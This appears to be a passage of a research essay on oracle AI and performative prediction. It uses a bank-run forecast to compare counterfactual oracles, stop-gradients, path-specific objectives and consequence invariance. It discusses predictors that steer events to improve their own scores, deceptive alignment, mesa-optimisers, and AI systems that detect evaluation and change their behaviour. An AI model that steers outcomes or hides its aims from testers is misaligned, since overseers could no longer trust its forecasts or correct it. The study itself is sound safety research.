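Their procedure is a version of the coin-flip scheme described earlier, in which only unread answers earn a reward. The unread cases, called erasures, are rare and random, and an automated process scores the answer under a proper scoring rule. In all other cases, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before people read the answer. The oracle's best answer is therefore the expected outcome given an erasure, and it earns nothing for an answer that persuades people to release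 it.

If the diagram has a single node for the outcome, a path runs from the answer through the outcome to the reward, because people sometimes read the answer and the outcome sometimes counts toward the reward. The graphical test then fails to rule out an incentive, even though the answer affects the outcome only when the outcome doesn't count. Splitting the outcome into a read version and an unread version removes the path. A modeller has to know about the shutdown and the erasure to draw the diagram this way, so the guarantee comes from the procedure, which the graph only represents.

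The procedure has weak points. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody can manipulate the automated scoring. They also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, since the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. When an answer is erased, the scoring also needs access to the correct answer. For example, an oracle will give a useful answer about whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

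If the bank faces a 0.2 chance of a run when the newspaper publishes nothing, the counterfactual forecast is 0.2, and publishing it raises the chance to 0.32. Armstrong and O'Rourke produced the same kind of gap between forecast and outcome in a small experiment, in which a simple network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company made 70% of its unread profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. A self-consistent prediction for that company would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on the erased cases but not on the published ones.

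Heitzig objects that a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it "describes the wrong world", since anyone who has read it knows that premise is false. For example, a bank manager who reads that the chance of a run is one in five may plan for that, when the forecast itself has raised the chance to nearly one in three.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants the forecast for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that turn into self-negating prophecies. A warning should report what would happen if nobody responded, because a forecast that already allowed for the response would look falsely reassuring. The bank manager, who has to deal with the response, needs a forecast that includes it.

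The same work proposes a version that erases answers only in the system's planning model, so every real answer can be read. But the system then has no outcomes from real days with erased answers to score its predictions against, so it has to rely on its model of those days.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig's alternative keeps the reader's response in the question but changes the form of the answer. He objects to asking for a self-consistent number because there may be several, and a system that picks one is making a decision about the reader's world. In his example, a startup founder asks for a forecast that investors will read. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true once announced, and the founder's question doesn't determine which to report.

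He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. A reader may narrow the set down and act on the narrower one, so the set should contain exactly the chances that could result from doing so. In symbols, the oracle reports the smallest set C for which

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C},

where f(C′) is the chance of the event if the oracle answers C′. The empty set counts as a subset, and f of the empty set is the chance when the oracle declines to answer. A classical result, the Knaster–Tarski theorem, guarantees that a smallest solution exists. The right-hand side can only grow as C grows, and that is all the theorem needs.

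If the answer must be an interval, it often runs from the chance with no answer to the fixed point reached by repeatedly announcing the latest chance. This holds if, as Heitzig assumes, the chance never falls or jumps as the announced number rises, and announcing a range never produces a chance outside those produced by announcing single numbers within it. For the bank, the sequence is 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and so on up to 0.5, so the oracle reports the interval from 0.2 to 0.5. The lower end is the counterfactual forecast and the upper end is the forecast that stop-gradient training finds. However depositors interpret the range, the real chance will be between 0.32 and 0.5, which is inside it.

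The rule leaves the oracle no discretion, but its designers still have to choose between two versions of it. With the two-fixed-point curve and a 0.30 chance without a forecast, the smallest set contains only 0.30, so the reader never learns that a forecast of 0.95 would also have come true. Heitzig defends this omission because a reader starting from no information would not arrive at 0.95. He also offers a wider variant that includes every self-consistent number, which here would be the interval from 0.30 to 0.95, and calls the choice between the two a real modelling decision. He leaves open how to learn the reaction to reports the oracle never makes, since only the report it does make has an observed outcome.

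### Path-specific objectives and the choice of default

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general recipe that covers both the stop-gradient and the counterfactual score. It considers systems that act repeatedly in an environment, and it divides the environment's state into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part. A delicate state is hard to write down a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. The paper's examples are a reader's political views and the price of an asset, since a system rewarded for moving a price might be committing market manipulation.

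The designer picks a default action and chooses which arrows in the diagram count. The path-specific objective of an action is the change in score, relative to the default, that the action causes along those arrows alone. Variables reached by other arrows keep the values they would have had under the default.

Their Proposition 1 applies this to the delicate state. They delete the arrows into it from the system's action and from the ordinary state, through which the action could otherwise reach it indirectly. No path then leads from the action to the delicate state, so the theorem rules out an incentive there. They show that, apart from a constant, the path-specific objective equals the ordinary score with the delicate state set to its value under the default. A system that is optimal for this objective in the real environment is therefore optimal for the ordinary score in the reduced diagram,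 so the reduced diagram shows its incentives.

For the newspaper, the delicate state is the run, and the objective is the Brier score on the run that the default forecast would have produced. The best forecast is then the chance of a run under the default:

| Default | Best forecast | Real chance of a run after publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Yesterday's forecast, once training has settled | 0.50 | 0.50 |
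| Always publish 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

There is no incentive on the real run in any row, but the forecasts range from 0.2 to 0.8. Publishing nothing as the default gives the counterfactual objective, and using yesterday's forecast gives the stop-gradient. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a default that does not depend on the current policy, because the standard convergence results for training then apply. The stop-gradient needs its own convergence condition because its default, the newspaper's own latest forecast, does depend on the current policy.

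The designer can estimate the delicate state under the default in three ways. The best is to simulate a trusted policy. Failing that, the designer can write down a rule for how the state normally evolves, or freeze the state at its present value. A poor estimate makes the score less accurate but does not bring the incentive back, as long as the estimate does not depend on anything the action affects.

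Experiments alone usually can't supply the estimate. They can for a single forecast, since the newspaper could publish the default on some days and record how often runs follow. But over several steps, the same variable may lie on both a kept path and a cut one. Suppose a striking forecast raises the newspaper's readership. Higher readership brings in advertising money, which the designer is happy to reward, but it also spreads alarm and makes a run more likely, and the designer wants to cut that path. Computing the objective then requires the readership under the actual forecast for the money and the readership under the default for the run, both for the same day, and an experiment can show only one of them.

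Each day has only one readership, so experiments can show the average for each forecast but not how the results of the two forecasts would be related on the same day. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved in 2005 that a variable in this position makes a path-specific effect impossible to identify from experiments. A simulator can avoid this problem by replaying the day with the same random draws.

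### States that break without anyone trying

Deleting the arrows removes the system's incentive to change the delicate state, but its actions can still affect that state. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third requirement, that the state be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet.

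Computer security makes a similar distinction between accidents and attacks. Requiring someone to type the name of a file store before deleting it prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. The path-specific objective makes sure that the system is not an attacker, which helps only if accidents are unlikely.

A bank that can fail because its depositors expect it to fail seems unlikely to be stable. Suppose the depositors panic when the published chance of a run reaches 0.5, and the chance of a run is 0.48 on days when they don't read the prediction. If a counterfactual oracle with no incentive to influence the bank makes a small error and publishes 0.51, the chance of a run jumps to 0.95. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, even random recommendations shifted users' tastes somewhat.

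One bad case is enough to show that a state is unstable, but proving that a state is stable is an open problem. The paper suggests that assuming stability is more reasonable for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures. It adds that deciding which states to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

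### A fixed dataset and a program that chooses

The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* keeps the outcome from affecting the score by finishing data collection before training starts. The training target is the probability that follows from a prior and a fixed set of records. In the diagram for a training run, the records have an arrow to the score and the published forecast has arrows to future events, but no arrows lead from those events to the records or the score. A later record of what happened can enter a larger dataset for a subsequent run, but it can't affect the run that produced the forecast. The design also forbids choosing between versions of the predictor by their effects after release, because that would restore the path from outside the training run.

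The design also uses a stop-gradient to protect the model's beliefs about the past. One suggested loss has a term for explaining the records and a term for predicting the future. The second term treats the model's explanations as constants, so errors about the future can't push the model towards a false account of the past. The paper does not show that this stop-gradient meets the formal condition it gives for ignoring consequences.

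Forecasts still affect events, so the predictor must learn their effects. The design treats a published forecast as an intervention, and the predictor estimates how likely a run would be if the newspaper were to publish q. A published forecast of 0.9 would normally be evidence that the bank was already weak, but setting the forecast to 0.9 by intervention gives no information about the bank's past and changes only what depositors do next. For the original bank, the only correct answer for each q is 0.2 + 0.6q, so the predictor has no alternatives to choose between.

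Learning those answers is hard because the records cover few of the forecasts the newspaper might have published. The paper suggests staging small, artificial cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI* that accurately evaluating such counterfactuals is an open problem.

Something must still turn the list of answers into one published number. That job goes to an outer program, called the Scaffold, which looks for a forecast that satisfies the performative consistency constraint:

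q = Q(run | the newspaper publishes q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In other words, the published number must still be the predictor's estimate after allowing for its own publication. For the original bank, the only solution is 0.5.

Before publishing, the program may also compare the risk of harm with the risk of staying silent. If silence means a 0.2 chance of a run, publishing a forecast of 0.5 raises the odds fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. A program that allows at most a twofold increase would withhold the only accurate forecast. The paper says that this check assumes silence is the cautious option.

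When there are several solutions, the program chooses between them by criteria that people have written down and can audit. With the two-fixed-point curve, both 0.30 and 0.95 satisfy the constraint exactly, so a consistency check can't separate them. The paper allows the program to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, which is 0.30. The program would then publish a forecast because of its effects. The paper's answer is that any such choice is visible in the criteria instead of hidden inside the predictor.

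Fornasiere and colleagues prefer a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits to the least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the rule also picks 0.30 here. But if the fixed points were 0.05 and 0.60, it would pick 0.60 and cause more runs. Heitzig offers his smallest set as another rule that leaves no discretion, though he notes that the Scaffold publishes a single output, whereas his method produces a set.

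When no solution exists, the paper suggests publishing the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the constraint. In Hudson's intensive care unit, that forecast is exactly 70%, the highest number that leaves patients without the extra care. It is 20 points below the resulting death rate. A lower forecast would miss by more, and a higher one would trigger the extra care and miss by more than 50 points. Withholding the forecast would not help if staff give the extra care only when a forecast is above 70%. Someone would have to decide in advance that a criterion about harm overrides the one about consistency.

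The people who write the criteria therefore choose the forecast, but only from those that the predictor's estimates allow. Suppose that, for the two-fixed-point curve, the predictor wrongly estimated the chance of a run after a forecast of 0.30 at 0.80. The forecast of 0.30 would no longer satisfy the constraint, and if the other estimates were correct, the program could choose only 0.95. Neither the criteria nor the audit would reveal the error.

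## From the best policy to a trained network

Once a designer has cut the path from the outcome to the score, no policy can raise its score by influencing the outcome. People who rely on the cut usually want to conclude that a particular trained network does not choose its forecasts for their effects, which is a different claim. Everitt and colleagues have this use in mind when they offer influence diagrams as a tool for predicting how machine learning systems behave.

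The theorem shows only that, with the path cut, the best-scoring forecast on each training question doesn't depend on what the forecast would cause. Concluding that the trained network isn't steering takes three more premises. The first is that training goes well, so the network's forecasts on those questions are close to the best ones. The second is that the questions people ask after release resemble the training questions, so its forecasts there should be close too. The third is that the network reaches its forecasts by estimating the chance of the event, and not by some other rule that happens to give the same answers.

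### How much a small average error allows

The error part of the Brier score, (p − q)², is how much a forecast's loss exceeds the best possible loss. The average of this excess over many questions is therefore the mean squared gap between the network's forecasts and the best ones.

Suppose this average is 0.001, which would be an excellent result. The gap could then be about 0.03 on every question. Alternatively, the forecasts could be perfect on all but one question in a thousand, where the forecast is 1 for an event that cannot happen. In general, the share of questions with a gap of at least d is at most 0.001/d², so up to 1.1% of the forecasts could be off by 0.3.

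Steering can produce an even smaller excess than this. Suppose training includes published forecasts and uses a stop-gradient, so the relevant gap is between the forecast and the chance of the event once the forecast is published. Publishing 1 for the original bank has an excess of only 0.04, so the newspaper could do it on one question in forty and still average 0.001. For the bank whose depositors panic at any forecast of 0.5 or more, publishing 0.95 leaves no gap, so a small average error doesn't limit how often the newspaper causes the panic.

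Other scoring rules change the size of the allowance. Treutlein and Hudson use a standard result that writes the expected score of any strictly proper rule as

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is a curve that bends upwards and g is its slope. The excess loss is G(q) − G(p) − g(p)(q − p), which is the height of the curve at q above the tangent line drawn at p. The Brier score has G(p) = p² − p, and the formula gives the squared gap again. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, treats confident errors more harshly. A forecast of 0.01 for an event with a chance of 0.9 has an excess of 0.79 under the Brier score and 3.8 under the logarithmic score. An average excess of 0.001 would allow that mistake on about one question in 800 under the former and one in 3,800 under the latter.

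### Questions that training rarely covered

These limits apply to the mix of questions in the training data. If the mix changes after release but the correct answer to each question stays the same, the new average excess loss is at most the training excess multiplied by the largest density ratio, which is the greatest factor by which any kind of question has become more common.

Suppose that one in a thousand training questions is about bank runs, and one in five is after release. The ratio is 200, so the limit on the average squared gap rises from 0.001 to 0.2. That limit guarantees almost nothing, since a forecaster who answered 0.5 to everything would never exceed 0.25. A network can also reach the limit. If it were perfect elsewhere and wrong by 1 on every bank-run question, its excess would be exactly 0.001 in training and 0.2 after release.

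For a kind of question that never occurred in training, the density ratio is infinite and there is no limit. The definition of an incentive doesn't cover such questions either. For questions that did occur, the limit gets looser the rarer they were in training.

Performative prediction adds a difficulty that the density ratio doesn't measure. Suppose the newspaper trained its network on records from before it published any forecasts, when the chance of a run was 0.2. If it now publishes 0.2, people read the forecast and the chance rises to 0.32. The question is the same and just as common as before, so the density ratio is 1, but the squared gap has grown from zero to 0.0144.

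### Two predictors with the same training record

Consider two networks trained on those old records. One reports the chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. The other works out the expected loss of every forecast it could publish, including the forecast's effects, and reports the one with the lowest loss. Forecasts had no effects in the training records, so the lowest-loss forecast was always 0.2, and both networks gave identical answers. After release, they differ. The table adds a network that reports the fixed point:

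| Rule the network follows | Forecast in training | Forecast after release | Real chance of a run | Real expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the chance without a forecast | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| Report the forecast that stays correct once published | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Report the forecast with the lowest real loss | 0.2 | 0 or 1 | 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.200 |

No measurement on the training records can distinguish these networks. Measuring their losses after release would distinguish them, but the steering network would have the lowest loss.

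Training on published forecasts, with a stop-gradient, would help in this case. The update would push the steering network's forecast down towards 0.8 when it published 1, and up towards 0.2 when it published 0. But for the bank with the panic threshold, the steering network would publish 0.95, and the average update would be zero because that forecast is correct. More data from published forecasts can only correct steering that makes forecasts inaccurate.

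Machine learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to a training procedure that could return many predictors with equally good scores on fresh data from the training source. To detect it, they retrained on the same data after changing something that should not matter, such as the random seed that sets a network's initial weights. They then compared the resulting predictors on stress tests, whose inputs deliberately differ from the training data. Predictors with the same score on ordinary test data behaved differently on the stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

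The variation between versions rules out the explanation that the training data simply favored a bad rule, because then every version should have the same defect. As an example of data that favors a bad rule, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks carried information in the training images, so the best predictor for those images had to use them.

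Under the full Brier score, the best-scoring forecaster has to steer. With the path cut, training neither rewards nor penalizes steering, and D'Amour and colleagues found that when training doesn't favor one behavior over another, accidents such as the random seed can determine which one a network learns. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that, without further assumptions, performance on the training source cannot identify the model that will do best elsewhere. Neither group studied forecasts that influence events. Their experiments make it plausible that identically scored forecasters will behave differently outside the training data, but give no reason to think that they will differ in whether they steer.

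*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, describes several rules that would all fit the same historical records but could differ in other situations. A predictor might try to maximise its total accuracy over every question it will ever get, and would then gain from a rapid stream of easy ones. If it tried to minimise its total error, it would gain from discouraging people from asking anything more. It might also try to be proved right in hindsight, and use later answers to bring about what it had forecast earlier. A predictor has no opportunity to do any of this on historical records, so training on them cannot penalise it.

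A counterfactual objective also doesn't guarantee that a predictor will ignore the effects of its answers. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer that impresses their friends. Likewise, a predictor asked about a world where nobody reads its forecast could choose an answer for its effect on the real world.

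### Optimised for a score, or optimising for something

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. In the paper, a system counts as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that rate highly on an objective represented inside it.

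Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, and the network it produces may be one too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. They call the criterion its search uses the mesa-objective, and the objective used in training the base objective. The designer controls only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training, and once training ends, the network's outputs depend on it alone.

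"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a system trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that had learned the second objective would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door. The paper calls this pseudo-alignment, meaning that the two objectives agree on the training data but not elsewhere. The bank forecasters fit the definition if one of them searches for the forecast with the lowest real loss. "Match what happens" and "match what would have happened anyway" agree on every historical record but differ when people start reading the forecasts.

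Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more troubling case, deceptive alignment, in which a network has learned what the base objective is and scores well on it as a means to some other end. Training on more kinds of questions might not expose such a network, because it would give the rewarded answer whenever it could tell it was in training.

They offer a toy model of when training would favor an inner search. An environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own strategy. Training can do P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidate strategies. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself in each situation costs c(x) of those bits, and training spreads the rest across all the situations. Each situation then receives a total of

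(P − c(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and c(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best amount of internal search is 5 bits, which raises the total only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. With 100 situations, it is 50 bits, which raises the total from 100 to 125. The more varied the situations, the greater the benefit of leaving the work to the network. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on questionable simplifying assumptions.

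A general forecaster faces very varied questions, many of them about people who plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about other optimisers could reuse the same machinery to optimise. Limits on computing time and a lack of memory between questions both work against an internal search. For the Scientist AI design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* specifies a predictor that keeps no state between questions, but it also adds computation per question through the Explainer, a learned component that proposes intermediate statements before the predictor answers.

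Even so, a forecaster can search without steering. It could search for the explanation that best fits the evidence, then report the probability that follows. It steers only if it searches over its own possible forecasts and rates each by what would happen if it were published. The toy model gives a reason to expect a capable forecaster to do some kind of search, but not this kind in particular.

### Whether a network adopts its score as an aim

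Researchers also disagree about whether a trained system ends up aiming at the score used to train it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online forum post, describes this dispute in reinforcement learning, where training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The researcher Alex Turner had argued that systems would aim at reward only under conditions too narrow to apply to future, more powerful systems. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post is a request for proofs, or at least experiments, that would show when each of them is right.

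Neither view would complete the argument for the stop-gradient, which removes a consistent pressure towards steering but leaves open what the network has learned. If Turner is right, we can infer little directly about a network's aims from the fact that steering earns no score, because the network need not aim at its score. If Branwen is right, it still matters what the network has taken its score to be. On historical records, the squared distance from what happened equals the squared distance from what would have happened without a forecast. A network that aimed to minimise the first distance would have a reason to steer after release, but one that aimed to minimise the second would not.

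### Testing a predictor by changing the depositors' reaction

One way to investigate a network's aims is to change its situation and see whether its behavior adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea, formally defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. In the paper's main example, a mouse on ice chooses between left and right, and cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9. If that probability drops to 0.1 and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left.

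Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether its design process is included. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. For the same reason, they treat the process of reinforcement learning as an agent and say that the frozen policy it produces generally is not one. A frozen forecaster can still adapt without retraining, however, if it reads a description of how depositors react and calculates its forecast from that description.

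Kenton and colleagues propose counterfactual adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. Applied directly to forecasters, the test would also flag honest ones. If the depositors' reaction changes from 0.2 + 0.6p to 0.2 + 0.2p, the fixed point moves from 0.5 to 0.25, and an accurate forecaster must change its forecast to match.

A more selective test changes the reaction but keeps the same fixed point. The curves 0.3 + 0.4p and 0.2 + 0.6p both have a fixed point at 0.5, so a forecaster that reports fixed points gives 0.5 for both. One that minimises its real loss gives 0.5 on the first curve, where the honest forecast scores best, and 0 or 1 on the second. For banks with two fixed points, the tester could vary which fixed point makes the outcome more predictable. If one bank has fixed points at 0.05 and 0.60, and another has them at 0.40 and 0.95, a loss-minimising forecaster would choose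 0.05 for the first bank and 0.95 for the second. A forecaster that always took the lower fixed point would choose 0.05 and 0.40.

In tests like these, testers are only asking the network more questions. They don't need access to its internals, but they learn nothing about cases they did not think to try. The tests may also fail if the network can recognize them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites evidence that AI systems have begun to detect when people are evaluating them and to adjust their behavior.

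The formal method in *Discovering Agents* doesn't avoid these problems either. Its guarantee of recovering the right diagram from experiments assumes that every agent plays optimally in every context and always breaks ties between equally good rules in the same way. A half-trained network may not play optimally, and the dispute about the bank forecasters is over which of the equally good rules they choose.

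Kenton and colleagues point out that a recommender has the same diagram whether or not it has the fault described earlier, in which its click predictions already include the effect of changed opinions. They conclude that incentive analysis from a diagram is reliable only when no such hidden dependence links the rules that govern the non-decision variables.

Another difficulty is that the test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that *Discovering Agents* can find an agent in one causal model and none in another, although the two are essentially the same model with and without some extra variables. It proposes a continuous measure, based on how accurately the assumption of a goal predicts a system's decisions. This measure still needs revealing questions, because on the old bank records "estimates the chance of a run" and "minimises its real loss" both predict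 a forecast of 0.2 every time.

### Machinery that training never rewards

The natural reply is that training does not favour a steering mechanism it never rewards. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a predictor trained on historical data may never learn to optimise outcomes, because doing so brings no advantage on data it cannot influence. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that reporting an estimate is simpler than maximising a score. Both require estimating the probability, but maximising the score also requires calculating what to report, and that calculation changes nothing in training.

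The reply is strongest against a mechanism that has no other use, but most of what steering requires has other uses. A steering forecaster needs to know how published forecasts change events. Training on historical records rewards that knowledge, because the records include polls that moved voters and credit ratings that moved investors. The forecaster also needs a way to compare options by their results, which helps it predict people who make such comparisons. But training on these records does not reward the network for applying all this to its own forecast.

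How much extra machinery that last connection takes depends on how the network produces its answers. If it estimates a probability and reports it, steering would need an additional step, and the simplicity argument applies. But suppose the network searches for the forecast with the best expected score, using everything it has learned about the world. On the old bank records, the search returns 0.2. After release, if the network has learned how depositors respond to the newspaper, the same search returns 0 or 1 with nothing added. In this network, honest forecasting would take extra machinery, to hold the outcome fixed while the search compares forecasts. The stop-gradient does this in the training software, but it does not put an equivalent inside the network.

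Training rewards outputs, not the purposes a mechanism could serve. The loss-minimising network gave the best possible answer on every record, so training favoured the mechanism that produced those answers. Training does not necessarily penalise a purpose that it doesn't reward. Penalties on large weights or long computations discourage mechanisms that need them, and training on published forecasts penalises steering that makes the forecasts inaccurate. A mechanism that gives accurate forecasts with small weights and a short computation avoids both kinds of penalty.

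In the comments on *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, one reader asks why anyone should worry about predictors that look beyond the current question, since the default is surely a predictor that doesn't. The reply is that this probably is the default, but no gradient pushes towards it and nobody can guarantee it or test for it. That seems a fair summary of what the argument from unrewarded machinery can support. The argument gives a reason to think steering is less likely, but how much less depends on facts about networks that the training objective does not determine.

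The reply's premise is doubtful for networks trained to predict human writing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that such systems may learn to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Much of what people write aims to persuade, so training does reward machinery that produces persuasive text. To address this, the design converts most sources into records of who said what. The training data would record that a certain spokesman said on a certain date that the bank was safe, instead of containing the sentence "the bank is safe". The predictor can then learn how people talk without learning to talk that way when asked for a fact. The paper sets out what this conversion must achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for it.

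The same paper acknowledges that a network could contain an inner optimiser that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. It mainly argues that such a network would have to be wrong in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training would rarely produce one by accident. This argument suits a design in which the network only estimates what each forecast would cause and a separate program decides what to publish, because the network could then steer only by giving false estimates. It would not protect a newspaper that printed its network's forecast directly, because an accurate forecast can also steer events.

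## Arguments that training rarely produces a steering predictor

In the Scientist AI design, a network could steer only through false estimates. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio's team try to show that training rarely produces a network whose false estimates add up to serious harm. Unlike the incentive theorem, their main theorem covers networks that are still imperfect.

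Fornasiere and colleagues outline the argument without mathematics. Training starts from random weights, and a random network has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many choices that fit together. Training moves the network towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed set of records, which contains no preference about what happens. The difficulty is that the network might pick up goals in between.

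Bengio's team therefore need to argue that, in between, the training signal does not push networks towards steering and networks rarely come to steer by accident.

### Exchanging one future for another

Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained to maximise the probability of its training labels has no such preference, but one whose loss counts one class double does. The test for this, consequence invariance, is to exchange outcomes that were equally likely beforehand and check whether anything changes.

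The exchange is a consequence shuffle, a one-to-one pairing of complete possible worlds. Paired worlds must share the same past, including every training record, and the shuffle must preserve the prior probability of every set of worlds. The simplest shuffle swaps heads for tails on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet.

Write σ for a shuffle and Q(y | x) for the predictor's probability of y given x. The formal definition has three parts:

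- A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle and every question.
- A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a predictor and its shuffled version the same loss.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to move from one predictor to another as it is to move between their shuffled versions.

The original bank has a shuffle of this kind. Suppose the reaction curve, 0.2 + 0.6p, is already known from past data, and the prior treats all forecasts as equally likely. We can pair each world with the one where the forecast p is replaced by 1 − p and the depositors' random draw E is replaced by 1 − E. A run happens when E is below 0.2 + 0.6p. In the paired world, a run happens when 1 − E is below 0.2 + 0.6(1 − p), which is the same as E being above 0.2 + 0.6p. So every world with a run is paired with one without a run.

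An invariant predictor must give a run after a forecast of p the same probability as it gives no run after a forecast of 1 − p. The true curve meets this condition, and a false curve can meet it only if its errors are symmetric. If the network falsely estimated that a forecast of 0.9 would lead to a run with probability 0.9, it would also have to estimate a probability of 0.1 after a forecast of 0.1. The program that searches for a self-consistent forecast would then find false solutions at both 0.9 and 0.1, so the network could not favor runs over calm.

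No such shuffle exists for the other bank, whose depositors panic at any forecast of 0.5 or more. If all forecasts are equally likely beforehand, the prior probability of a run is the average of 0.30 and 0.95, which is 0.625, and the prior probability of no run is 0.375. A shuffle can exchange only events with equal prior probabilities, so it cannot exchange these two.

Even for the original bank, the mirror shuffle does not exclude a newspaper that pushes the bank towards either extreme because extremes are easier to predict. The full Brier score gives forecasts of 0 and 1 the same loss, so such a newspaper would treat the mirrored outcomes alike. Excluding it would require a different shuffle.

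### The posterior passes, and an outcome-based objective fails

Proposition 5.3 of the paper states that the posterior is consequence-invariant. The posterior probability of y given x is the prior probability of y, x and the records together, divided by the prior probability of x and the records. A shuffle does not change the records, because they lie in the past, and it preserves every prior probability. The numerator and denominator therefore stay the same, so the posterior does too.

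A predictor that always answers 0.5 is invariant, so invariance does not imply accuracy. A randomly initialized network is almost certainly not invariant, because its errors favor some outcomes by accident. Bengio's team therefore requires the objective and the training process to be invariant, not the network itself.

They also argue that an objective that rewards outcomes must fail the invariance test. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, and the objective gives a lower loss to the one whose release makes event A more likely than event B, where A and B had the same prior probability. A shuffle that exchanges A and B should reverse the ranking. But an invariant objective gives each predictor the same loss before and after the shuffle, so it cannot have favored one for this reason. This argument covers a standard class of violations. They leave for later work exactly how the formal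 property relates to the plain rule that training must never score, rank or select a predictor for its consequences. They also say the formal property is hard to test or certify from a predictor's answers.

In symbols, the loss they suggest, with its stop-gradient on beliefs about the past, is

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)),

where D is the set of records, Q_past covers the predictor's beliefs about the records and what explains them, Q_future covers its predictions, and sg is the stop-gradient. The design needs past and future events to share causal mechanisms, so that what the network learns from the records carries over.

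The team have not analysed whether this satisfies the formal requirement. It may not, because a single network uses the same weights for questions about the past and the future. The stop-gradient blocks the path through the network's stated beliefs, but the future term still changes those weights, which may also shift the answers about the past.

### A random walk that follows its forecasts

The paper's example is a number z that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be up, and if that probability is between a quarter and three quarters, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is correct once published, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor gives.

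A predictor could use this freedom to bring z to 10 by publishing three quarters whenever z is below 10 and one quarter whenever z is above it, and no accuracy test would detect this.

The relevant shuffle is a mirror. It exchanges up and down, z and −z, and a forecast of q and one of 1 − q. Invariance then requires

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

The steering predictor publishes three quarters at z = 5, so the rule would require it to publish one quarter at z = −5, which would push z further from 10. It publishes three quarters there too. Because it breaks the rule, a consequence-invariant predictor cannot behave like it.

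The paper states two limits on this result. First, the mirror test does not rule out steering towards a target that the mirror leaves in place. For example, a predictor that always pulls z back to 0 satisfies the rule by publishing one quarter when z is above 0 and three quarters when z is below 0. Second, the protection depends on how many shuffles move the target to separate alternatives that the predictor's language can express, and the paper does not analyse that number. If a target had 999 equally placed alternatives, an invariant predictor could bring it about at most one time in a thousand. With a single alternative, the limit is one time in two. A predictor that pulled z towards 10 from the positive side and towards −10 from the negative side would pass the mirror test even if both places were harmful.

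The result also depends on the prior. The mirror counts as a shuffle here only because the example assumes all forecasts are equally likely beforehand.

### The loss-band bound

Invariance is a property of the training signal, so it does not establish how often training produces a steering predictor by accident. The argument that this is rare relies on a bound on probabilities.

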